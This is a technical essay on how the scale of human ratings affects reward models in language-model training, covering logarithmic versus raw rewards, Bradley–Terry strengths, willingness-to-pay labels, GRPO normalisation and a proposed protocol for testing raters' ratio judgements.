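A reward doesn't need a true zero, because adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since the optimal policy depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) therefore treats all rewards that differ by a per-prompt constant as equivalent, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends the result to several other divergence measures.

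Doubling the rewards makes the policy favour the best response more strongly, but doubling β as well restores the original probabilities. Changing the unit therefore has the same effect as changing β. Developers have to tune β anyway, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that they often adjust it during training to keep the divergence near a target. But the same β applies to every prompt. If raters used a unit half as large for medical questions as for everything else, all the medical rewards would double, and changing β could not correct this.

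The last row squares the original rewards. This makes the second step three times as large as the first, though the two were equal before. Changing β scales both steps by the same factor, so it can't make them equal again. A curved distortion therefore changes the result of training.

A reward, then, needs an interval scale with one unit for all prompts, though each prompt may have its own zero. Whitfill and Slocum prove that changing the shared unit and shifting each prompt's zero are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the ranking of models by total reward. Their proof uses a model that flips a coin to decide whether to answer like model 1 or model 2. Its total reward must be halfway between the totals of those two models, and a nonlinear transformation of the totals would not preserve this.

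Order is nearly enough in one case, when β approaches zero. The ideal policy then gives almost all its probability to the best response to each prompt, whatever the sizes of the gaps. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves for a family of transformations that the choice of curve stops mattering in this limit. But a real model, unlike the ideal policy, can't perfect its answer to one prompt without affecting its answers to others. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a training run, 27% ended with a worse loss than they started with, although the average improved. The sizes of the gaps matter if training improves some answers at the expense of others.

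### Raw magnitudes or logarithms

A developer with magnitude estimates M could use them directly as rewards, r = M, or take logarithms, r = ln M. With logarithms, exp(r/β) becomes M^(1/β), so when β = 1, training doubles an answer's odds relative to an answer rated half as high, wherever the two are on the scale. If the raw ratings are the rewards, going from 20 to 40 raises the odds far more than going from 10 to 20.

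A rater's choice of unit changes the gaps between raw rewards but not the gaps between logarithmic ones. If a rater multiplies all the ratings for one prompt by 5, the raw gaps for that prompt become five times as large. The logarithms all rise by ln 5, so the gaps between them stay the same. A rater who starts with a new modulus for every prompt therefore does no harm if the developer takes logarithms.

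Logarithms also remove the most common distortion that Steingrimsson and Luce found for loudness, W(p) = a·p^k. Suppose a rater compares response y with a standard s and states the ratio R. In the separable representation, ψ(y)/ψ(s) = aR^k. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln R = (1/k) ln ψ(y) − (1/k)(ln ψ(s) + ln a)

The last term is the same for every response that the rater compares with s, so it cancels. The factor 1/k only rescales the reward. The logarithm of the rater's uncorrected number is therefore as good a reward as ln ψ, even though the multiplicative property fails whenever a differs from 1. If the developer used R itself as the reward, the exponent would make the scale nonlinear.

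But all the responses to a prompt must be compared with the same standard. Otherwise a worse answer can get a higher reward, even from a perfectly accurate rater, who will call an answer of magnitude 40 "twice" a standard of 20 and an answer of magnitude 30 "three times" a standard of 10.

When raters compare two responses directly, the constant a doesn't cancel either. A rater who overshoots by 20% would state a ratio of 0.83 for two equally good responses. It would remove this error to ask for the comparison in both orders, take the logarithms of the two ratios, reverse the sign of one, and average them.

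Taking logarithms of ratings requires a true zero, which training itself does not. Ratings of 10, 20 and 40 are equally spaced in logarithms (0.69 apart), but adding 5 to each gives 15, 25 and 45, with steps of 0.51 and 0.59. This problem disappears if people perceive only differences and express them as ratios, as Torgerson's conjecture allows, because the logarithm then recovers the difference they perceived.

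Very low ratings also cause problems. On a logarithmic scale, 0.01 is as far from 1 as 100 is, so a careless choice between 0.1 and 0.01 for a useless answer can outweigh careful judgements of good ones. Zero and negative ratings have no logarithm, so the scale has no place for an answer that does harm.

### The ratio scale in the Bradley–Terry model

Developers who train on choices already use the logarithm of a ratio scale, since a Bradley–Terry reward is the logarithm of a response's strength. Multiplying every strength by 10 leaves the odds of each choice unchanged, but squaring the strengths turns odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1. Strength is therefore measured on a ratio scale, which is a scale where only the unit can be chosen freely.

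The model has its own version of the triangle rule. If a beats b with odds of 2 to 1, and b beats c with odds of 3 to 1, then a must beat c with odds of 6 to 1. But these are odds of being chosen, which depend on how reliably people choose as well as on how much they care.

If an attentive rater and a tired one both think that *a* is better than *b* by one unit, the attentive rater might pick *a* 95% of the time and the tired one 73%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to each rater's choices gives a gap of about 3 for the first and 1 for the second. A gap of 1 with a steeper S-curve would fit the first rater's choices equally well, but *MixDPO* (2026) points out that existing methods use one slope for all raters and prompts. With a single slope, more consistent choices produce a larger fitted gap, so an obvious but trivial spelling mistake can affect rewards a lot.

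Pooling many people's choices doesn't solve this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that win rates can't identify the response with the higher average value unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage in value. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer response a by 2 units and 40% prefer response b by 6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a wins 53% of comparisons, although b is better by 1.2 units on average. If everybody preferred a by 0.12 units, it would also win 53%, so no amount of data on how often a beats b could distinguish these two populations.

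More decisive choices make the problem worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for people whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and who each make one comparison. If the S-curve has a large slope η, any method of choosing a policy from their comparisons can lead to one whose average value is lower than the best policy's by a factor of about η/2. At the extreme, people who always pick the response they prefer reveal how they rank the responses but not how much more they value one than another.

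### Two policies and three rewards

Averaging raw magnitudes rather than their logarithms can change which policy scores higher. Suppose policy A's answers to two prompts have true magnitudes of 1 and 9, while policy B's answers both have a magnitude of 4. Policy A has the higher average magnitude, 5 against 4, but policy B has the higher average logarithm, because its geometric mean is 4 and policy A's is 3.

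| Reward | Average for A | Average for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | (1 + 9)/2 = 5 | 4 | A |
| ψ^0.4 | (1 + 2.41)/2 = 1.70 | 1.74 | B |
| ln ψ | (0 + 2.20)/2 = 1.10 | 1.39 | B |

The second row shows what happens if the developer uses raw numbers from raters who report ψ^0.4. The raters have ranked every answer correctly, and their numbers pass both of Narens's tests, yet B now wins. B wins whenever the exponent is below 0.5, the point at which the two policies tie, and A wins above it. Stevens and Greenbaum's listener K had an exponent of 0.4 by estimation and 0.9 by production, so if text raters' exponents varied as much between tasks, the choice between estimation and production could determine which policy wins.

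B has the higher average logarithm for any positive exponent. For example, raising all the magnitudes to the power 0.4 multiplies both averages by 0.4, giving 0.44 for A and 0.55 for B.

Despite this stability, the right choice between A and B depends on what users need. If the magnitudes are minutes saved, A saves a user ten minutes over the two prompts and B saves eight, so A is better for anyone who wants to save time. If users abandon a product after one bad answer, B may be better. With logarithms, equal proportional improvements count equally, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 4.5 to 9. Average logarithms rank policies in the same order as the product of their magnitudes, which is 9 for A and 16 for B.

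Halpern and colleagues describe the same dilemma for groups of people. One response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the group and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but the product is higher for the first response. Measuring the individual values more accurately won't settle whether to maximise the sum or the product, because that is a question about what matters.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) objects that Bradley–Terry rewards treat every improvement alike, and applies a curve that gives diminishing returns to improving an already good answer. With any such curve, the result depends on the constant added to all rewards for a prompt, which raters' choices don't determine. The method therefore subtracts the reward of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the curve, which in effect sets a zero point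 that ordinary training doesn't need.

People's preferences between policies could settle which scale the reward needs. Whitfill and Slocum show that if a person's preferences between policies satisfy standard axioms of decision theory, some reward exists whose total over all prompts reproduces those preferences. That reward could be ψ, ln ψ or another function. Ratio judgements about single answers can't show which, because ψ and ln ψ both describe the same judgements.

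### Averaging raters with different exponents

Now suppose that two raters judge all the answers, one with an exponent of 0.4 and the other with 1.5. For magnitudes of 1, 4 and 9, the first rater gives 1, 1.74 and 2.41, and the second gives 1, 8 and 27. The averages are 1, 4.87 and 14.7. On these averages, policy A scores 7.85 and policy B scores 4.87, although B scores higher on the first rater's numbers alone. This happens because the second rater's larger numbers dominate the averages. The averages also don't follow a power function with any single exponent, so a developer can't undo the distortion by raising them to a power.

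Averaging the logarithms gives ln ψ multiplied by the average exponent, 0.95. This only rescales the reward, so B wins, as it does on each rater's logarithms separately.

This works only if both raters judge every answer, and paying several people to rate everything is expensive. In Whitfill and Slocum's training data, each example came from one labeler. If the two imaginary raters had divided the prompts between them, the gap between a 4 and a 9 would have been 0.32 in the first rater's logarithms and 1.22 in the second's. Training would then give the second rater's prompts nearly four times as much weight as the first's.

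Splitting the answers to a single prompt between the two raters would be even worse. If the first rater judged the answer with magnitude 9 and the second judged the one with magnitude 4, they would give 2.41 and 8. The worse answer would get the higher reward, whether or not the reward is the logarithm of the rater's number.

A developer should therefore have the same person rate all the responses to a prompt, and could then divide the logarithms of each person's ratings by their standard deviation. This puts raters with different exponents on a common unit, but only if they saw equally varied responses. If a rater happened to get pairs of nearly identical responses, the division would exaggerate the small differences between their ratings. Assigning prompts to raters at random makes this less likely.

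### Asking what an improvement is worth

In Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay method, people put a price on improvements instead of rating single answers. Training makes the gap in reward match the stated sum w by minimising

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

A $5 improvement then counts five times as much as a $1 improvement. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, given enough data, this procedure finds the model that people most prefer. The proof assumes that the stated sums are accurate and that every extra dollar is worth the same to a person.

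They hired five labelers, some undergraduates and some freelancers experienced in this kind of work. The labelers said naming a sum made each judgement take about 6–10% longer. On a small set of examples that several of them judged, their agreement was about 67%. One pair with a high value, 6.34, contained a full answer about data structures and a response that was only the error message "#NAME?". A pair with a low value, 0.13, contained two accurate explanations of the phrase "nuclear family".

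In one variant, labelers gave a reference improvement a value of 1 and valued other improvements relative to it, rather than in money. This is magnitude estimation with a modulus of 1, applied to improvements. It has an advantage over rating single answers, because an improvement has a true zero (no improvement). Hagerty and Birnbaum's students also seemed able to judge ratios of differences, even though they didn't judge ratios of single adjectives. A ratio scale of improvements also suits training, because only the differences between rewards matter. But Whitfill and Slocum pooled these numbers with the sums of money, so their results can't show whether this variant works better.

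The method did well in the small experiment with models that differed on three prompts. Training on sums and training on choices led to different models in 48 of the 401 cases. The sums led to a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the alternative in 44 of those, and the choices did so in 16. (The two figures add up to more than 48 because labelers were sometimes indifferent.)

In a second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the labelers and supplied either the exact gap in reward between two responses or only which response scored higher. The model trained on gaps earned 50% higher average reward than the other model, and it did better after 2,000 steps than the other did after more than 14,000. But these gaps contained no human error, so the experiment shows how much perfect numbers would help.

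The third experiment used the labelers' actual numbers and standard chatbot training. The first five rows below show the percentage of held-out pairs in which the trained model ranked the preferred response higher.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on stated values |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as rated by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
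| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Using stated values instead of choices hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but it did better on substance and worse on style. That is the desired result if labelers attach larger values to substance. The differences are modest and depend heavily on β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, accuracy weighted by stated value was 75.6% with stated values and 47.2% with choices. With β at 0.25, both methods ranked only 34% of all pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The results favour stated values at every setting, but the size of the advantage varies too much to rely on.

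Whitfill and Slocum also argue that their labelers' values contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because the values cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would. This is weak evidence, because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of one pair and doesn't restrict how gaps are distributed across different pairs.

Money is also a questionable common unit. A dollar is worth more to a poor labeler than to a rich one, which is partly why Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's values by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of wealth, but it also removes any real difference in how much labelers care about the quality of answers. Even for one person, the tenth dollar may matter less than the first. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) analyses a related measure, the payment people would accept to switch to the option they didn't choose.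 It finds that curvature in the value of money can change the order of preference strengths, most easily when the sums are small.

Nobody in the experiment paid anything, either. Whitfill and Slocum reply that economists often find little difference between real and hypothetical payments. But most of those economists studied goods that people would use themselves, while a labeler who puts a price on correcting dangerous medical advice is valuing a stranger's safety. If people distort numbers like "six times", they may also distort "$6", and nobody has applied tests like Narens's to these dollar values.

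Other researchers avoid asking for numbers. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) argues that people find it hard to report cardinal values and easier to say whether a preference is strong or weak, which many datasets already record. Kaufmann and colleagues go further and rank whole comparisons by strength. If a person prefers a to b more strongly than c to d, the difference in reward between a and b must be larger than the difference between c and d. Under reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings determine the reward except for its unit and zero point, which gives the interval scale that training needs.

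Kaufmann and colleagues infer these rankings from signals such as response time instead of asking people for them. People tend to choose faster when a preference is strong, but some people are faster than others, so the method compares times only within one annotator. In tests with simulated response times, it matched Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% of the data. Real response times also depend on how long and difficult a text is, so the method could need more data with real annotators.

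### What existing methods assume about ratings

The simplest way to use ratings is to train a model to predict them. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) did this with German-to-English translations in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen people rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose between the same translations, arranged in 400 pairs. The researchers subtracted each rater's average from that rater's ratings and divided by the rater's standard deviation. They then averaged the results over raters and fitted a model to them by least squares. For the choices, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model.

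Both reward models raised the translation system's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with choices. Least squares treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and the standardisation treats raters as differing only in their zero and unit. The gain with ratings suggests that these assumptions were good enough to be useful, even if they may not be true.

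A margin loss keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but asks for a larger gap when the ratings are further apart. Lambert gives the version from Llama 2 as

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where σ is the S-shaped curve and m is the margin. If a rater gives the chosen response a 5 and the rejected one a 2, then m is 3. This treats one step on the rating scale as one unit of reward, although a unit of Bradley–Terry reward already has a meaning in terms of odds.

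The mismatch would be enormous for raw magnitude estimates, because ratings of 40 and 10 would give a margin of 30, or odds of about ten trillion to one. Using the logarithm of their ratio instead gives a margin of 1.39, or odds of 4 to 1. Even then, the loss keeps falling as the learned gap grows past the margin, so it doesn't keep the learned gaps in proportion to the ratings. Whitfill and Slocum use a squared loss, which does penalise gaps that are too large.

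Other methods treat ratings as classes. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated robots from ratings such as "bad", "ok" and "good". Unlike a choice between two clips of a robot's behaviour, such ratings can show that both clips are bad. The method rescales each clip's predicted total reward to between 0 and 1 and divides this range into classes. It sets the boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the person put there. A clip is most likely to belong to a class when its rescaled reward is at the midpoint of that class's range.

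This requires less of the raters than equal steps would, but it pulls all the clips in a class towards the same value. If "good" runs from 0.4 to 0.8, training favours 0.6 both for a clip that barely qualifies and for one that is nearly excellent. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) criticise this in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* and prove that a rater's real reward function may not be among the solutions.

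Kharyal and colleagues' own method, R4, uses only the order of the classes. It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. They prove that if the ratings contain no errors, the best solutions are exactly the reward functions that put every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower one.

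That guarantee is attractive when nobody trusts the sizes of the ratings, but it leaves the gaps between classes undetermined. This matters less for robots, because the reward for a clip is a sum over many moments, and ordering many such sums restricts the sizes of the parts. A chatbot's answer usually gets a single reward. For answers of magnitude 1, 4 and 9, rewards of 1, 4 and 9 would fit R4's objective equally well as rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Policy A beats policy B under the first set of rewards but ties with it under the second.

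### Current practice

Researchers still propose ways to use the sizes of ratings, as in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), but none has become standard, according to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook.

Even if a developer collects good numbers, training may discard some of the information in them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, generates several responses to each prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average score and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction is harmless because it only shifts each prompt's scores by a constant, but the division puts each prompt's scores in a different unit, so the sizes of score differences can no longer be compared across prompts.

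In Whitfill and Slocum's example, correcting a medical error is worth 100 and nicer style is worth 0.2. With two responses per prompt, the scores for the medical question might be 100 and 0, and those for the other question 0.2 and 0. After the subtraction and division, both pairs become 1 and −1. The algorithm therefore gives the two improvements equal weight, which is the mistake cardinal feedback was meant to prevent. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) confirms that with groups of two the division preserves only the sign of the difference.

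Larger groups keep some information about the relative gaps within a prompt, but still lose the common unit. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the effect when answers are either right or wrong. An improvement on a prompt that the model gets right 5% or 95% of the time gets a weight of about 4.6, compared with 2 for a prompt it gets right half the time. The weights therefore depend on how often the model succeeds, not on how much anyone cares about the prompt.

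Developers can leave out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved the quality and variety of responses when the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry style model. It attributes the improvement to the fact that the division magnifies noise when a group's scores are close together. Developers who train on magnitude estimates have another reason to leave it out, because the division cancels raters' judgements of how much one prompt matters compared with another.

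## Checking rater numbers before training

Before training on ratio ratings, a developer can test whether each rater's numbers meet the requirements of a ratio scale. No published study appears to have run the commutative or multiplicative test on the ratings behind a reward model, or on language models that grade answers. The closest test on text is Sprouse's, which used sentences.

The protocol below is a proposal. Most of its parts come from published experiments, but nobody seems to have combined them. Raters first repeat some of their judgements, then state ratios for every pair in small sets of responses, and finally make separate choices between the same responses.

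### What researchers have checked so far

Consistency checks on AI graders mostly test how they order responses. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) looks for circular rankings, in which a grader puts A above B, B above C and C above A. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts cases where a grader scores one response higher than another but does not prefer it in a direct comparison. A grader could pass both checks and still use "twice" for a different ratio each time.

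*A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) comes closer to magnitude estimation. It fits power laws to a model's numerical judgements of visual features, but a good fit cannot establish a ratio scale for either a model or a person.

*CritLens* (2026) describes a tool for making decisions with the Analytic Hierarchy Process and reports the nearest thing to a triangle test. For 20 decisions on topics such as travel and electronics, a language model generated 117 tables of ratios, each ratio giving how many times as important one criterion was as another. The standard measure of inconsistency is zero when every triangle in a table holds, and users of the method accept values up to 0.1. Only 67 of the 117 tables (57.3%) met that limit.

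The tool then adjusted the ratios until every table passed. Adjustment may help someone who needs a decision, but it would defeat the purpose of a test, because adjusted numbers agree with one another whether or not the original judgements meant anything. The model was also comparing criteria, not responses. Many other studies that use language models this way skip systematic consistency checks, according to *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026).

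### Stage 1: repeat the same judgements

The first check is to have raters repeat their judgements. If a rater calls one answer twice as good as another on Monday and six times as good on Thursday, no rule about ratios can hold for their numbers. Repeats also show how much a rater's answers vary, which determines how many judgements the later stages need.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four kinds of consistency. A rater should give similar answers to the same item at different times, to the same content in different words, and to the same responses in a different order. The rater should also take consistent positions on different items that involve the same value.

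Existing data often fail such checks. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items. In 20% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The figure was 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. The PluriHarms figure is probably too high, because only three of the seven pairs of prompts meant the same thing. For those three, 71% of the differences were 15 points or less and 17% were more than 30.

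In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical each time. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference to report. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the sample doesn't show how often people change their ratings of identical items. But it suggests leaving greetings and other routine replies out of a test.

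A planned repeat test gives a clearer rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one response in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
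| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Ignoring ties, someone who picks one of two responses 80% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The difference between "slightly" and "much" is in the expected direction, but with only 75 comparisons it could be due to chance. The researchers then kept only the "much better" judgements for their model, which left 291 of 821. That makes the data more reliable, but a developer who wants to know the sizes of preferences needs to keep some of the small ones.

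Other raters have been more consistent with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, compared with 52% expected from random answers. But the raters agreed only weakly with one another about overall similarity, at 0.37 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

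Raters who give consistent answers may still be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeated ratings can't reveal when one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". A narrow question, such as how much time an answer would save, leaves less room for different interpretations.

The best repeat data on magnitude estimation itself come from judgements of sentence acceptability. In *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018) had about 135 people per method judge sentences twice in one sitting. They then checked whether a significance test gave the same result both times for each of 150 pairs of sentences. They also compared the first set of judgements with those of a new group.

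| Method | Conclusions that changed, same people | Conclusions that changed, new people |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation, logarithms | 18 of 150 | 28 of 150 |
| Magnitude estimation, logarithms standardised for each person | 15 of 150 | 21 of 150 |
| Five-point scale, standardised for each person | 11 of 150 | 17 of 150 |
| Choice between the two sentences | 13 of 150 | 15 of 150 |

The differences between methods in these counts were not statistically significant, and no conclusion reversed direction. Standardising helped most with new people, as expected if individuals spread their numbers differently. But these results are averages over many raters, and a developer who relies on one rater per prompt needs to know how stable that rater is.

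AI graders also need to score each response more than once. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores for each response from each grader, with some randomness in the grader's output. At least one score in five differed from the grader's most frequent score for that response. Turning off the randomness would make all ten scores identical but no more accurate. Changing the wording of the request or the order of the responses between repeats is a better test.

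Dropping unstable raters can shift the average rating as well as change how noisy the data are. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't use a questionnaire about those traits instead of repeated ratings to identify unstable raters.

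### Stage 2: state a ratio for every pair

In the second stage, a rater sees five responses to one prompt, two at a time, and estimates the ratio of the time one would save to the time the other would save. This takes 10 judgements, or 20 if the rater judges every pair in both orders.

The developer should check the order of the ratios before their sizes. If c is better than b and b is better than a, the ratio of c to a should be larger than both the ratio of c to b and the ratio of b to a. Fagot checked this rule in the brightness data and found 19 small violations in 300 instances. All of them occurred when people compared one light with several standards, and none when they compared several lights with one standard, which is another reason to give a rater the same standard throughout a set.

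Three further rules apply to each rater separately. The reverse rule requires that the rater's two stated ratios for a pair, one in each order, multiply to 1. The triangle rule and the four-item rule follow from the multiplicative and commutative properties, as derived earlier.

The four-item rule is awkward to test with ready-made responses, because a rater can't adjust a text's quality the way they can adjust a tone's volume. Adding a useful fact also changes the text's length and perhaps its clarity, and the rater may not consider any of five responses exactly twice as good as another.

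A ladder of graded answers could replace the knob. The developer writes many versions of one answer, each slightly better than the last. The rater picks a version twice as good as a given one, and later starts from that pick and looks for a version three times as good. Starting from the same given version, tripling first and then doubling should lead to the same final pick. If each version were 10% better than the last, 24 versions would cover a factor of about nine, and the rater could always get within about 5% of the quality they wanted. The developer doesn't need to know these percentages, because the test requires only that the versions be in the right order.

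*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows that people can recover an order of this kind. The benchmark contains responses written at known levels of quality. When people compared responses directly, the resulting order had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended one, against 0.15 when they scored responses with a rubric. But they preferred the better response in only 67% of direct comparisons, and about two-thirds of that advantage over chance was associated with differences in length. If the better responses on a ladder are also longer, raters could satisfy the commutative property just by judging length.

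The versions should therefore be about equally long, and the rater should see them without rung numbers. Otherwise the rater may count rungs or facts and calculate the answers, like the man who numbered the eight weights in his head. Even a well-made ladder tests only the qualities that vary along it, so a rater who passes a test of completeness may still judge tone poorly.

### A worked example with invented data

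Suppose a rater compares four responses, a, b, c and d, and gives the ratios in the middle column.

| Comparison | Stated ratio | Ratio if W(p) = 1.5p |
|---|---|---|
| b to a | 2 | 3 |
| c to b | 3 | 4.5 |
| d to a | 3 | 4.5 |
| c to d | 2 | 3 |
| c to a | 9 | 13.5 |

The four-item rule holds because both routes from a lead to c: "twice" and then "three times" through b, or "three times" and then "twice" through d. The triangle rule fails because 2 × 3 is 6, but the rater said c was 9 times a.

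All five answers are consistent if the rater's numbers are always too small by a factor of 1.5. The true ratio of b to a is then 3, and the true ratio of c to b is 4.5. These multiply to 13.5, which matches the corrected ratio of c to a, 1.5 × 9. The responses then have magnitudes of 1 for a, 3 for b, 4.5 for d and 13.5 for c.

The developer may not need the correction, because the factor of 1.5 shifts the logarithms of all three ratios to a by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them correct. The logarithms are 0.69 for b, 1.10 for d and 2.20 for c. The gap between c and d is therefore 1.10, which equals ln 3, and c is really three times as good as d. The direct comparison of c with d would give ln 2, or 0.69, which is too small.

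Giving the standard, response a, a logarithm of 0 makes the gap between a and b 0.69 when it should be 1.10. To fix this, the developer can have the rater compare a with a disguised equivalent, such as a close paraphrase. This rater should answer 0.67, because 1.5 × 0.67 is 1. The logarithm of 0.67 is −0.41, and placing a at −0.41 restores the gap of 1.10. An exact copy would work less well, since a rater who recognised it would answer 1.

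Five answers are not enough to establish this correction. The same answers would also fit magnitudes of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for a, b, d and c exactly if the rater used "twice" and "three times" accurately but said "nine times" for a ratio of six. The logarithms of the stated ratios to a would then give a gap of 1.10 between c and d, when the correct gap is 0.69.

The missing comparison, between d and b, can show which account is right. On both accounts, d is 1.5 times as good as b. A rater whose numbers are always too small by a factor of 1.5 will call the two equal, while a rater who exaggerates only large ratios should give a number close to 1.5.

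The developer can also check the numbers by reversing the pair. If the factor of 1.5 applies to fractions too, this rater should say that a is 0.22 times as good as b, because 1.5 × 0.22 is about a third. If they say "half", the correction for multiples doesn't work for fractions, and the developer should ask only one kind of question or estimate a separate correction for each.

When no constant factor works, a developer could fit a more flexible curve, as Bernasconi and colleagues did with all ten pairs of five cities. The developer should fit any curve to a rater's answers on some sets of responses, then check how well it predicts the same rater's answers on others. A correction fitted to one rater should not be applied to another, because Fagot's estimates of the constant factor ranged from 1.02 to 2.05 among the 15 people in the brightness data.

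### Stage 3: compare the ratios with choices

In the last stage, raters choose the better response in separate pairs, without giving numbers. The developer then compares the logarithms of the stated ratios with the log odds of the choices, which equal the differences between Bradley–Terry rewards.

If the hypothetical rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with strengths equal to the true magnitudes, they will pick c over d with odds of 3 to 1.

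| Choice | Logarithm of the direct ratio | Difference between logarithms of ratios to a | Log odds of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| d over b | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| c over d | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| c over b | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The log odds match the differences measured against a. The direct ratios also lie on a straight line when plotted against the log odds, but the line misses zero by 0.41, the logarithm of 1.5. An offset like this therefore indicates a constant factor, while a bend indicates a more complicated distortion. The slope is 1 here only because of how the example was set up. With real raters, it depends on both how consistently they choose and the power of ψ, so the choices can't determine that power.

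Measuring log odds one pair at a time takes many votes per pair. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, estimated the share of people who would prefer each response by collecting ten votes per pair from a language model playing randomly chosen personas. The variance of such an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of votes, and with ten votes it is still large. If the true share is 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, and going one standard error either way gives log odds from 0.7 to 2.5. Collecting all ten votes from one person would add another problem, because they might remember their earlier answers and repeat them.

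It is more efficient to ask for one choice on each of many pairs and fit a single curve to all of them:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(i + s · ln R(x,y))))

Here, s is the slope and i is the offset. Li and colleagues found a similar advantage in spreading judgements across more prompts. With 50,000 labels in total, they trained better graders from one label on each of 50,000 prompts than from ten labels on each of 5,000, although the two training methods also differed.

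Ratios and choices can disagree even when the ratios are sound. When two responses differ only by a spelling mistake, the log odds of choosing the correct one will be large, but a sensible rater will give a ratio close to 1. A rater who says that one response is three times as good as another, but usually chooses the other, is more worrying.

The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allows a rough version of this comparison. If there were no ties and every pair in a group had the same chance of a given choice, 58.6% agreement on "slightly better" pairs implies that people picked their usual favourite 71% of the time, and 73.9% agreement on "much better" pairs implies 85%. The log odds are 0.88 and 1.70, so "much better" would be worth about twice as much as "slightly better". The test had ten participants, so the true ratio could be very different, but a larger test of this kind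 could replace weights that developers now choose by hand.

### How many judgements each rater must make

Several of the experiments on the senses could have missed sizeable violations, so "no significant difference" is a poor standard for passing a rater. In an equivalence test, the developer instead decides in advance how large a violation would matter, and a rater passes only if the data rule out anything larger. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* discusses how to plan such tests.

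For the triangle rule, the quantity to test is

D = ln R(b,a) + ln R(c,b) − ln R(c,a)

which is zero when the rule holds. For the invented rater it is ln(6/9), or −0.41. Suppose the developer will tolerate a factor of 1.25, which is 0.22 in logarithms. The rater passes if the 90% confidence interval for their average D lies entirely between −0.22 and 0.22. They fail if it lies entirely outside that range. If it crosses one of the limits, the result is undecided and the rater needs more trials.

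The margin should depend on how the developer intends to train. When the rewards are logarithms and β is 1, a mistaken factor of 1.25 between two responses changes their odds after training by 25%. When β is 0.1, the same mistake changes the odds by a factor of about nine, because training raises 1.25 to the tenth power.

The number of triangles needed also depends on how much a rater's answers vary between occasions. The table shows roughly how many are needed for a rater who obeys the rule perfectly to pass 80% of the time.

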